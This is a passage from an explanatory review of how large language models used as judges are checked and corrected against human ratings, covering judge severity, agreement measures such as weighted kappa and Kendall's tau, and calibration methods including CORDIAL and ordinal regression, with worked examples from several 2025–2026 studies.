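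The corrections made no demonstrable difference to the judges' ranking. Of the 66 pairs of judges, 16 changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. When Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges, a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance.

This is good evidence against a very large effect. The cheap Llama 3.3 70B had the highest kappa before the correction (0.367), and nothing in the test suggests that its leniency made it look like a much worse judge than it is. The result also shows that a large difference in severity can be unimportant for some uses of the scores.

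But the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 12 judges had kappas between 0.18 and 0.38 on the full set of essays, so the test could have detected a reversal only if it spanned more than half of that range. The kappas of the top five judges were only about 0.03 apart, and their order is uncertain with or without a correction. The result supports choosing a judge without first correcting for severity, but it doesn't show that the correction never changes which judge is best.

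### Correcting severity with anchor essays

In an analysis that was not preregistered, Sunkavalli used essays with existing human scores, called anchor essays, to correct each judge's scores. Subtracting the average difference between a judge's scores and the human scores on 100 anchor essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With ten anchor essays, the error fell to 167. A straight-line correction, which can also stretch or compress a judge's scale, reduced it to 154 with 100 anchor essays.

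Most of the error remained because the judges and the human graders often disagreed about which essays were better. The human scores also contain errors, since they come from online platforms that don't identify the graders.

The correction matters more when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. It still misclassified about a quarter of the essays, which is far too many for a judge that decides on its own who passes.

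Anchor essays can also help detect a change in the judge's version. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new judges would detect four of the five changes in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

### Ratings and comparisons in one model

Katoch and colleagues combine a many-facet Rasch model for ratings with a model for pairwise comparisons. Both use the same quality value, θ, for each language model. In a comparison, the log odds that model A beats model B equal the difference in their θ values plus terms for answer order, answer length, and whether the judge belongs to the same family as either model. Ratings can therefore help estimate θ for a model with few comparisons, and vice versa.

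They fitted the joint model to comparisons and ratings from MT-Bench. These are the estimates, with the probability each one implies when two models are otherwise equal:

| Effect | Estimate in logits | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer appears first | −0.165 | 46% |
| Answer is longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | 54% |
| Model belongs to the judge's family | +0.411 | 60% |

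The interval for length, 0.058 to 0.268, excludes zero, so that effect is fairly secure. The printed interval for position, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the upper end is probably missing a minus sign, because the estimate would be in the middle of the interval if the upper end were −0.076.

The family effect is the largest and the least well supported. The paper gives no interval for it and describes GPT-4 as the judge. With only one judge, the ratings and comparisons can't show whether OpenAI's models win more often because GPT-4 favors them or because they are better. The paper also doesn't explain why models from the judge's family received the largest upward corrections, when removing favoritism should lower their estimates.

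Katoch and colleagues report no severity estimate for MT-Bench. If GPT-4 gave all the scores, its severity would affect every model equally and couldn't change their ranking.

Their simulation is more relevant to severity. It compared 30 models under six schedules for deciding which models meet, with ratings making up 10%, 50% or 90% of the data and 50 trials per setting. The joint model outperformed simple averages in almost every setting, and its advantage was greatest when the schedule was unbalanced. In those cases, the accuracy of simple averages stopped improving well below that of the joint model, even with the largest samples. This supports correcting for judge effects when the joint model's assumptions hold, but a simulation can't show that they hold for real judges.

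The joint model assumes, as Katoch and colleagues acknowledge, that each language model has a single dimension of quality. If one model is better at coding and another at creative writing, their ranking will depend on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains. The joint model also assumes that a judge applies the same criteria when it rates one answer as when it compares two. A judge that rewards accuracy in ratings but style in comparisons would produce a θ that mixes the two.

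### When severity cancels out

Severity usually cancels out when the same judges rate every model and the goal is only to rank the models, but not when judges are unevenly assigned across models. Suppose two models produce responses like the one in the worked example. If the lenient judge rates 70% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's, and the strict judge rates the rest, the models average 4.04 and 3.44 despite being equally good. Giving each judge the same share of both models' responses removes the difference.

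Judge severity always matters for absolute levels, such as the share of responses that pass a cut-off. It also matters for comparisons over time if the judge changes between tests, because a stricter judge can make an unchanged model appear to get worse. Re-rating some of the old responses with the new judge shows how much of the change comes from the judge.

Even a single judge's severity can affect a ranking if the language models differ in how much their responses vary. In the running example, model B averages 3.73 and model A 3.70. A stricter judge that gave every response one point less, except those already at 1, would put A ahead by 2.80 to 2.75, because it would no longer distinguish A's many ones from its twos. A more lenient judge can favor B instead, like the one in the section on rank tests that gave a 5 to every response deserving a 4. A many-facet model with one quality value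 for each language model would not capture this effect, because it assumes that A's and B's responses vary equally.

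## Checking and correcting a judge against human ratings

Besides differing in severity, a judge may use a narrower range of scores than people do or prefer different responses. To check for such differences, evaluators have people rate some of the same responses and calculate how well the two sets of scores agree. Some measures of agreement compare only the order of the responses, while others also compare the scores themselves.

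### What each measure compares

Pearson's correlation treats both sets of scores as interval data and measures how closely they follow a straight line. It stays the same if the judge adds a constant to every score or multiplies every score by a positive constant. Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Like the rank tests, it passes the relabeling test, but the distance between two scores depends on how common they are.

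Kendall's rank correlation compares responses two at a time. If the judge and the human raters put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, the version that allows for ties (tau-b) is

τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T_h) × (N − T_j)]

where N is the total number of pairs, T_h is the number that people tie and T_j the number that the judge ties. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do, leaving out the pairs that people tie and counting the judge's own ties as half.

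Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also compare levels. Both have the form

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa weights each disagreement, usually by the square of the difference between the two scores, and estimates the disagreement expected by chance by pairing the judge's scores with human scores at random. Alpha estimates chance disagreement by drawing both scores from a single pool of all the ratings. Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two scores by the number of ratings that lie between them, so it also works with ranks.

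### A perfect order with no correct scores

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table adds an invented second judge that uses only two values:

| | Low judge (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | Two-value judge (7, 7, 7, 8, 8) |
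|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spearman's correlation | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Pair accuracy | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scores that match the worker's | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Summaries scored 7 or more (worker: 3) | 0 | 5 |

The low judge is perfect on all four measures of order, but it gets every score wrong and accepts none of the summaries the worker would use. Its alpha is lower than its kappa because kappa's chance level already includes the judge's tendency to score low, while alpha counts that tendency as disagreement. The two-value judge does better on kappa and alpha, but it accepts everything. Either judge would give an evaluator the wrong share of usable summaries.

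Ties affect the measures differently. The two-value judge orders six of the ten pairs correctly and ties the other four. If it broke those ties at random, its pair accuracy would still average 0.80, but its tau-b would fall to 0.60 on average. Kendall's correlation can therefore be higher for a judge that gives many tied scores than for one that guesses, so a report of either measure should include the share of pairs the judge leaves tied.

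### The spacing inside weighted kappa

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators and found that they rarely explained how they handled ties or invalid answers. For ordinal scores, it recommends weighted kappa or another coefficient that takes order into account. Unlike a rank correlation, weighted kappa can detect a judge that scores everything too low. But weighting disagreements by the squared difference between scores assumes that adjacent scores are equally far apart.

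Suppose people rate 100 responses from 1 to 5, with 20 responses at each level. Two judges match these ratings, except that the first rates every 5 as a 4 and the second rates every 1 as a 2. Both have a weighted kappa of 0.94. If the five levels are instead labeled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the first judge's kappa falls to 0.56 and the second's rises above 0.99. Using absolute differences instead of squared ones still assumes a spacing between levels, and it also changes the result. The low judge's kappa would be 0 instead of 0.20.

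An evaluator who knows which errors matter can penalize those errors more heavily. For a medical service, a judge giving a 4 to a response that people rated 1 may deserve a far larger penalty than a judge giving a 5 to one they rated 4. Publishing a table of how often each human score occurs with each judge score lets readers apply their own penalties.

Reducing the ratings to pass or fail removes the spacing problem but creates another. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are then equal, so reporting all three adds no evidence. Kappa is lower than this shared value when the judge and the human raters pass different shares of the responses. In one of their examples, people pass 10 of 100 items, and the judge passes five of those 10 and no others. The accuracy is 0.95, the correlation 0.69 and kappa 0.64. None of these figures would change if the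 judge's numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails were swapped, so you can't tell from them whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

The choice of measure depends on how the scores will be used. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tests agents that write research reports, and its scores for 72 reports had Spearman correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with experts' ratings. These correlations support using the scores to rank reports, but not to determine how good a report is. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a judge to pass a correlation test and then a kappa test. Reporting both kinds of measure can also help explain poor agreement. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that Krippendorff's alpha was nearly the same as Spearman's correlation for three judges, even where agreement was low. The judges therefore disagreed about the order of the responses, not just about how strictly to score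 them.

### 33 judges of workplace tasks

Lyu and Thompson's main study gives the clearest evidence that a real judge's scores can match human ratings in order but not in level. It uses an existing survey in which people with experience in an occupation rated AI responses to tasks from that occupation. On the nine-point scale, 1 means that the response needs complete rework, 7 that it is just sufficient without edits, and 9 that it is of superior quality. Lyu and Thompson compared 4,501 of these ratings with scores from 33 judge configurations, each a combination of a model, a prompt and settings. The models came from six families and included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B. Many configurations shared a model, so the 33 judges are not independent.

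All 33 ordered the responses better than chance, and 25 had a pair accuracy of at least 0.60. But their estimates of how many responses were acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers:

| Configuration | Pair accuracy | Average score minus workers' average | Share scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
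| Same model, responses scored together with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

The first two rows have almost the same pair accuracy, although their average scores are 4.4 points apart. GPT-OSS-120B's average score is nearly right, but its acceptance rate is 17 percentage points too high because its scores are less spread out than the workers' and many fall just above the cut-off. Llama gave nearly every response the same score, so it ordered only 5.1% of the pairs that workers ordered.

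These differences matter when an evaluator chooses a judge. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the tasks in half, chose a configuration on one half and tested it on the other. Choosing by pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Choosing by the error in that share reduced the average error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Choosing by the average score gave the largest error, 17.3 points, because it always selected GPT-OSS-120B.

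Even the agreement about order may reflect surface features of the responses. A simple regression on word frequencies, given the response but not the task, reached a pair accuracy of 0.643, higher than the median judge (0.631) and close to the best (0.658). The comparison somewhat favors the regression, which was trained on 36,649 worker ratings, while most of the judges were given few or none. The same AI models also wrote responses in both the training and test sets, so certain words may have revealed which model wrote a response. Still, barely outperforming word counts is little evidence that a judge can tell whether the work is correct. More validation studies should include this kind of baseline, which is easy to run.

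### A better order and worse averages

A new prompt made the fine-tuned Qwen judge better at ordering responses but worse at comparing tasks and occupations. With the original prompt, the judge scored one response at a time. The new prompt included all the responses to a task, usually five, and a set of scored examples. Pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, and the rank correlation with individual worker ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263. But the correlation between the judge's and the workers' average scores fell from 0.215 to 0.096 for tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 for occupations.

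This can happen if a judge that is given five responses together mainly ranks them against each other. A judge that gives every set the scores 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 may order each set perfectly, but every task then averages 7. The Qwen judge's scores changed in this direction. The share of their variance accounted for by differences between tasks fell from 29.5% with the original prompt to 11.8% with the new one.

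Lyu and Thompson fixed the expected directions and minimum sizes in advance, then replicated the reversal on 4,646 ratings of other tasks by other workers. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not hold for other models. With the same change of prompt, four other models also ordered responses better, but none showed a clear loss in the averages. The new prompt also asked for one rating instead of answers to a long survey, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scoring responses together.

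### What the human ratings can support

Each response in the survey has only one human rating, so when Claude Opus 4.7 gives a 3 and the worker gives a 7, we can't tell which rating is unusual. Random variation between workers would lower every judge's pair accuracy, but it wouldn't make judges score lower on average, so the differences in average score are better established than the weak agreement about order. The occupation averages are especially noisy. When Lyu and Thompson split the workers in each occupation into two groups, the groups' averages correlated at only 0.05.

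The workers are also only a reference group, and a strict judge may notice errors that they miss. The study shows that Opus can't replace these workers when estimating how much AI output they would accept, but it doesn't show that the workers' 61.1% is correct.

Collecting several ratings per response would help, though people may still disagree for good reasons. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that more than one rating can be reasonable when a rubric is open to interpretation, and that making raters choose only one hides this. Combining several ratings also requires choices, such as how to round an average that falls between two levels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used a set of learner essays for which 46.8% of the average human ratings fell halfway between two levels. For the whole set, one judge's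 scores averaged 0.46 levels below the human ratings when the halves were rounded up, 0.23 below when the averages were left unrounded, and almost the same when the halves were rounded down.

Another judge is a poor substitute for human ratings. On seven ordinal test sets in the same study, three LLM judges and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers without writing text, agreed with one another more than with people. The LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention, so some of these errors may come from the instructions rather than the models.

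### Five parameters for correcting a judge

Once an evaluator has some human ratings, they can also help correct the judge. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average error, as Sunkavalli did with anchor essays. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, offer a more flexible one that starts from the judge's probability for each score and predicts the probability of each human rating. It has five parameters:

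- Temperature makes the judge's probabilities less extreme, or more so.
- Offset moves every score up or down by the same amount.
- Gain stretches or compresses the scale. With scores numbered from 0 to 4, a gain of 2 and an offset of −2 turn 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 2 and 4.
- Concentration determines how closely human ratings cluster around the corrected score.
- Strength determines how much weight the judge gets compared with the overall distribution of human ratings.

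If q(y) is the judge's probability for score y after the temperature adjustment, the main version predicts a human rating of z with probability

P(z) = ρ × Σ q(y) × G(z; sy + d) + (1 − ρ) × π(z)

where the sum runs over the judge's possible scores. The offset is d, the gain is s, the strength is ρ, and π(z) is the share of human ratings at z. G is a bell-shaped curve centered on the corrected score. Its height at z is proportional to exp[−λ(z − sy − d)²], where λ is the concentration.

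Suppose a judge is 96% sure that a review deserves three stars, while people usually rate such reviews one star higher. The settings, invented for this example, are a temperature of 2, an offset of 1, a gain of 1, a concentration of 1 and a strength of 0.9. Overall, 5% of human ratings are one star, 5% are two stars, 10% are three, 30% are four and 50% are five.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
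| Judge's probabilities | 0% | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| After temperature | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| After offset, gain and concentration | 0% | 4% | 27% | 51% | 18% |
| After strength | 1% | 4% | 25% | 49% | 21% |

The most likely rating moves from 3 to 4. A correction with only a strength parameter couldn't do this, because it can only mix the judge's probabilities with the overall distribution of human ratings. The probability of a 4 would never exceed its overall share of 30%, however often people gave a 4 when the judge gave a 3.

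The correction isn't fully ordinal, because it treats a one-star offset as the same at both ends of the scale and its bell curve uses squared differences. Evaluators can test these assumptions by checking how well the corrected probabilities predict held-out human ratings.

### Does the correction preserve the order?

Wang and colleagues prove that this correction can't turn a higher reading into a lower prediction. One reading is higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to every score "or above", which is the stochastic dominance condition from the section on averages. The proof has three steps:

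1. If the center of the bell curve moves up, high ratings become more likely relative to low ones. For two centers c₁ < c₂, the ratio of the curves is proportional to exp[2λ(c₂ − c₁)z], which increases with z.
2. The gain is positive, so a higher judge score always has a higher center. A higher reading therefore puts more weight on the curves with higher centers.
3. Mixing both predictions with the same overall human ratings, in the same proportion, can't reverse their order.

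The readings must still be in order after the temperature adjustment. They always are if the judge assigns all its probability to a single score each time. The tested models came close to this, with an average probability of 92% to 96% on their top score.

The guarantee covers the five-parameter correction but not the full method, which combines several versions of that correction with three standard calibration methods, one of which can reverse the order of scores. With 20 human labels, the full method noticeably reversed some neighboring scores in at most 10% of fits, compared with 45–80% for two methods that are more flexible.

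Because the correction preserves the judge's order, it can't fix mistakes in that order. If a judge gives a clear 4 to one response and a clear 3 to a better one, the corrected predictions will keep them in the wrong order.

### Results with 5 to 100 labels

Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL on three sets of Amazon reviews, predicting the reviewer's star rating, and on transcribed video clips labeled with one of seven levels of sentiment. They used four small open models from 2024, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a method gave the correct label. Lower is better, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

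CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 comparisons with 5 to 100 human labels. With 20 labels, the results for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

| Log loss | Music reviews | Beauty reviews | Software reviews | Video sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.34 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 5.81 |
| Temperature only | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| Three standard methods combined | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
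| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the model less confident, which a single temperature parameter achieves. CORDIAL adds a much smaller gain. The combination of three standard methods needed 28 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL with 20. CORDIAL gives better probabilities, but the most likely ratings from the two approaches were equally accurate.

Less restricted methods outperform CORDIAL when there are enough labels. Dirichlet calibration, which has 30 parameters on a five-point scale and 56 on a seven-point scale, clearly outperformed it from 500 labels on two of the four datasets, 1,000 on another and 2,000 on the last. Dirichlet calibration fits chance patterns in small samples, but with many labels it can correct errors that an offset and a gain can't describe, such as confusing 2 and 3 but no other ratings.

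The tests are quite different from most LLM judging. Predicting a reviewer's own rating is a more clearly defined task than deciding how helpful an answer is, and newer models may make different errors than the ones tested. CORDIAL also requires the judge's probability for every score, which commercial services may not provide.

### Ordinal and linear corrections

The method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* converts the judge's score probabilities into a position on a latent scale, then fits an ordinal regression that predicts human ratings from that position. The human ratings have their own cutpoints, which can be unevenly spaced, unlike CORDIAL's equal steps. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with 20 to 320 human labels and six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. On average, it gave more accurate predictions and better probabilities than the uncorrected judges. It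 outperformed an ordinary logistic regression on BigGen Bench's five-level ratings and did about as well as the regression on Chatbot Arena's pairwise comparisons.

If it uses only the judge's scores, this method also keeps the judge's order, provided that higher judge scores go with higher human ratings. Adding features of the response can change the order. For example, all six judges gave longer responses lower scores than people did, relative to their other ratings. Correcting for length would therefore move longer responses up, whereas the usual correction moves them down because judges are thought to prefer long answers. The data are observational, so the real cause may be something associated with length.

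In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) predict the human rating from the judge's score and an embedding of its written explanation, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. One version uses linear regression, which treats the ratings as interval data. Another treats them as unordered categories, so neither version is ordinal.

These are the results of the linear version with Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging:

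| | Human-rated examples | Squared error, before and after | Spearman's correlation | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 7-point scale | 859 | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| Chatbot responses, 5-point scale | 2,030 | 2.23 → 1.43 | 0.15 → 0.24 | 0.13 → 0.19 |

For summaries, the squared error fell by more than half, but Kendall's correlation also fell slightly. Ties may explain part of that drop, because Prometheus gives whole-number scores and the regression gives decimals that rarely tie. For chatbot responses, both measures improved, which suggests that the explanations contained useful information missing from the scores. Agreement with the human ratings was still weak. This approach has far more parameters than CORDIAL, so it suits an evaluator with hundreds of human ratings better than one with 20.

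### What calibration can't repair

Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges by replacing each score with the average worker rating of the responses that received it. They adjusted these averages so that they never fell as the judge's score rose. On other tasks, this reduced the error in the average rating to 0.003 points or less for every configuration with nearly complete scores. But the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual worker ratings. The best calibrated judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with about 1.94 for predicting the overall average worker rating for every response.

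Calibration couldn't do much better because the judges and workers disagreed about individual responses. Some of that disagreement came from differences among workers, which no judge could predict. If those differences made up half of the variance in single ratings, even a perfect judge would explain only the other half. With one worker rating per response, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from judge error.

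Calibrated averages also have too little spread. Suppose the responses that a judge scores 5 have an average worker rating of 6.8, and workers give 60% of them a 7 or higher. Calibration turns every 5 into 6.8, so a cut-off of 7 rejects all of these responses. In the study, applying the cut-off to calibrated averages left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Stretching the scores to match the workers' standard deviation would restore the spread but make individual predictions worse. Explaining 8.5% of the variance implies a correlation of 0.29. At that correlation, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is larger than if the judge gave every response the same average score.

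Calibrating the quantity that the evaluator will report works better. Predicting the probability that a worker would give a rating of 7 or more, then averaging those probabilities, reduced the error in the overall share of such ratings to 0.1 percentage points or less. But using the share from the human sample did equally well without a judge. The judges' scores also added little precision to estimates from a small human sample. In theory, the best judge could reduce the standard error by at most 4.3%.

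*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* corrects a pass rate using the judge's error rates on human-labeled responses. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's responses, and in the labeled sample it passes 90% of acceptable responses and 40% of unacceptable ones. If x is the true share of acceptable responses, then 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.7, so x is 60%. This corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which responses the judge got wrong. The confidence interval for x must also account for uncertainty in the two rates estimated from the labeled sample.

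These corrections assume that a judge makes the same errors in the labeled sample as in the data being corrected. That assumption is risky when comparing models. In Lyu and Thompson's study, which model wrote a response accounted for 34.6% of the variance in the fine-tuned judge's scores when the judge scored responses together, and 5.8% in the workers' ratings. Noise in the single worker ratings exaggerates the difference, but the judge may well favor the style of particular models. If it gives two models' responses a 7 where workers would give one model's a 6 and the other's an 8, a single correction for both models leaves that bias in place, so an evaluator needs human ratings of responses from every model in the comparison.
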